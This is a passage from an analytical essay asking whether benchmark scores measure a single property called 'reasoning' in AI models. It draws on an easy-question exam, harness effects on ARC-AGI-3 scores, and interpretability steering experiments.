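Writing out a long solution takes accuracy as well as understanding. A person who gets 99.99% of moves right has less than a 4% chance of completing the 32,767 moves for 15 discs without a mistake. If she fails, we don't conclude that she never understood the puzzle. The experiment therefore separates finding the method from carrying it out without error, both of which affect a puzzle score. Whether "reasoning" covers both depends partly on what we want the word for, but we can't tell from a single score which one a model lacked.

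### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Current models get so many ordinary questions right that researchers have started to study how often they make mistakes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four. In each family, three questions vary the wording, objects or layout of the fourth, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026).

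The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to get a whole family right on every try, the average for those five fell to 85.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, at 92.4%.

A stricter scoring rule was bound to lower the scores, so the drop alone doesn't show that rewording a question makes the models less accurate. Four questions asked four times each give a model sixteen chances to make a mistake. If it is right 97% of the time and its mistakes fall at random, it will get all sixteen right only 61% of the time. The best models did far better than that, so their mistakes must have been concentrated in certain families. They could also solve every family when one success in four tries was enough, so their failures were lapses on questions they were able to answer.

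To find out whether the variations matter, we would need to compare two kinds of inconsistency. One model might miss one answer in sixteen, on a question it gets right the other three times. Another might miss four, all on the same wording. Both models fail the family, but only the second has a problem with wording. That second kind of failure is harder to reconcile with the claim that "reasoning" names one quantity, because the quantity should be the same however the question is phrased.

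To find weak spots, Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, got it wrong at least once in four tries. The 85.8% figure is therefore not an estimate of how reliable models are on easy questions in general.

The exam's most useful evidence about what scores track comes from comparing two kinds of question. Questions that depended on seeing something in a picture accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with these than with questions about text and symbols. Since more time ought to increase reasoning, the difference shows that the total score reflects at least two things, reasoning and the ability to read pictures. A model that gets a picture question wrong may have reasoned well from a misreading of the picture.

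Kelly and colleagues noticed in a pilot study of 500 questions that broad categories mixed several skills, so they divided them into 23 narrower ones and tried to make each question test only one skill. These categories are a good basis for studying whether different kinds of reasoning fail together. But only two of them cover cause and effect, while thirteen cover following awkward constraints, so the exam provides little evidence on that question.

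### The same model, 30 points apart

Changing the software around a model, called the harness, can affect its score much more than changing the questions. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness and 100% on the same games with one adapted to OpenAI's models. Other leading models show similar gaps. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 without naming the harness, but Faisal reports 81.2% with the standard harness, so the higher score presumably comes from an adapted one.

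| Model | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The two harnesses rank the top two models in different orders, so changing the spacing between scores cannot turn one of these columns into the other.

OpenAI had found the cause in July, when it looked into GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores. After every move, the standard harness deleted the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again from a list of past moves and some brief notes. Once that record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. Fixing both problems raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, which suggests that the original score was a poor measure of the model's reasoning. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48%.

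The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the organisers made their choice because they wanted the same conditions for every company's models. ARC Prize now publishes both results and says that they answer different questions. The standard harness leaves a model to decide what to write down for later, and ARC Prize thinks a truly general AI should manage with that. This is like the cook and the pilot with their thermoscope. Deciding what to write down is a real skill, and a buyer whose own software throws away a model's reasoning should look at the standard score. But someone who wants to know whether the model can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game should trust the higher score, because a model that couldn't do this would not get 100% just by keeping its own notes.

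That argument works only if the added software doesn't solve the tasks itself. ARC Prize also tested GPT-6 Astra, the model before 6.2, in a harness that let it run code. The model wrote a program to find its way through a maze, then others to deal with guards and patrols. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. The adapted harness in the table, by contrast, only preserves what the model has already worked out.

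ARC Prize's full results for GPT-6 Astra also cover different levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts. Raising this setting seems to be the closest researchers can come to increasing reasoning itself from outside the model.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
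| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the adapted harness with no reasoning effort beat the standard one at maximum effort by 34 points. Scores with the adapted harness are so close to 100% that more effort can barely raise them.

In the first two rows of the standard column, the score unexpectedly drops by half when effort goes from none to low. If the score tracked the amount of reasoning, more reasoning should never lower it. One possible explanation is that a model with private reasoning turned off does its thinking in the notes, which the harness keeps, while a model on low effort does some of it in private, where the harness deletes it. Somebody could check this guess by comparing the notes from the two settings. If it is right,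 the standard score depends on how much useful thought survives from one move to the next, which is a rival to reasoning as the quantity the test measures, just as *T*/*P* was a rival to temperature.

People who compare models can easily miss differences in the harness. ARC Prize's results page lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% and GPT-6, released two months later, at 99.95% in the same column, although the first score comes from the standard harness and the second from the adapted one. With the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large increase. The page also lists Inkling 2 Small and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which had similar scores on the second version of ARC-AGI, 81.7% and 83.9%. On the third version, they scored 2.55% and 72.44%. The two versions may measure different abilities, but unless both models used the same harness on the third version, the difference could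 come from how the harness handled their memory.

Changing the harness can show that a low score had a cause other than poor reasoning. It can't show whether the reasoning behind the high score is one property or several, because every harness tests the model on the same games. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty telling what the user wanted. This is one writer's impression, but it is a reason to test a model on more than games before deciding what its 100% score measures.

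### Changing the model itself

Training is the crudest way to change what goes on inside a model. Faisal mentions a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. Beam 1.0, a language model from Reflection, scored 23.5% on ARC Prize's own list, though the tasks may have been different. A model with only 76 million parameters is very unlikely to be good at mathematics or law. Training seems able to greatly raise a score on one reasoning test without producing anything that would help much on others.

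Interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of models, can make more precise changes. At each step, a language model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, *h*. To find a "direction" for some behaviour, researchers average these lists over text that shows the behaviour and subtract the average over text that doesn't:

*v* = mean(*h* with the behaviour) − mean(*h* without it).

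They then replace *h* with *h* + α*v* while the model generates text, which is called steering. A positive α should produce more of the behaviour and a negative α less.

The best evidence for a single property comes from Yihuai Hong and colleagues' *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2025). In several open models, they found a direction that separated questions that call for reasoning from questions that call for recall, and steering along it changed how well the models did on the reasoning questions. This is close to what we would expect on the one-property view. But the direction might represent the kind of question the model is given, and so control which abilities the model uses. Those abilities could still differ from one another, even if a single direction controls them all.

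Other results suggest that reasoning has several components. In 2025, Constantin Venhoff and colleagues studied small versions of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and found separate directions for backtracking, expressing uncertainty and trying out examples. They could strengthen or weaken each behavior. If "reasoning" names the whole collection, then reasoning is more like one of Boyd's clusters than like temperature.

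Later that year, in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff and colleagues compared reasoning models with the base models they came from, which have had no training in reasoning step by step. They steered a base model at the points where a reasoning model would have used a particular habit. Steering only 12% of the tokens closed up to 91% of the gap in scores. So the base model apparently had most of the necessary skills already but used them at the wrong times. Nobody could have discovered this cause of the scores by correlating them. But both tests, GSM8K and MATH-500, were mathematics, so the result leaves open whether logic and planning depend on the same habits.

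Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues, examined a wider range of tasks within one model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add 36 and 59, the model used one pathway to estimate the sum and another to get the last digit. Asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, it first represented Texas and then Austin. When the researchers replaced its representation of Texas with one of California, it answered Sacramento. When it wrote a rhyming couplet, it represented the word "rabbit" before it began the second line, and when the researchers suppressed that representation, it wrote a line ending in "habit".

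These experiments show that the model used intermediate steps and planned ahead, at least in these cases, and that it used different machinery for arithmetic, for chaining facts and for planning. It did reuse some parts, since those that add a 6 and a 9 were also active in text that needed that addition but had nothing to do with explicit sums. Overall, this favours several properties over one at the level of mechanism. It doesn't settle the matter if "reasoning" names a function, because different mechanisms can perform the same function, as when a person who carries the 1 and a calculator both add. Freiesleben's doubt that such mechanisms are broad enough to count as reasoning also applies here.

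Steering experiments can also mislead, because a direction that seems to represent reasoning may instead correspond to words like "wait" and "therefore", which are more common in written reasoning than elsewhere. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026), George Ma and colleagues tested internal features that seemed to respond to reasoning. Inserting a few typical words into text that contained no reasoning activated many of these features.

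A large change in a score can have a mundane explanation, as an experiment from late 2026 shows. GPT-6 Astra edited 0.016% of the weights in a small open model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, and Qwen's score on MATH-500 rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) explains that the unedited model repeated itself until it ran out of space on 93% of the problems. After the edit, it did so on 33.1%. In its default setting, with long-form "thinking" mode off, the unedited model scores 44% to 52%.

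So the Qwen edit mostly removed an obstacle. Astra also edited Gemma 3 270M, a Google model that rarely gets stuck in this way, and its score rose from 6.8% to 7.7% at most. The models differ in other ways, and a very small model may have little ability to improve. But if the Qwen edit had given the model new mathematical ability, we would expect it to do clearly better than the original with thinking off, and it doesn't. The sixfold rise alone therefore doesn't show that reasoning is located in 0.016% of the weights.

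In a fairer test, researchers would find a direction using only mathematics problems, then steer the model with it on logic puzzles and planning tasks that share no vocabulary with those problems. They would also give the model spelling and recall questions, and separately count answers lost to repetition or bad formatting. If strengthening and weakening the direction changed performance on mathematics, logic and planning together without changing the other results, the direction would be a good candidate for what "reasoning" names in that model. If performance changed on mathematics but not on planning, the word would be covering at least two things. For the strongest models, only the developers and people they give access to the weights can run this test.
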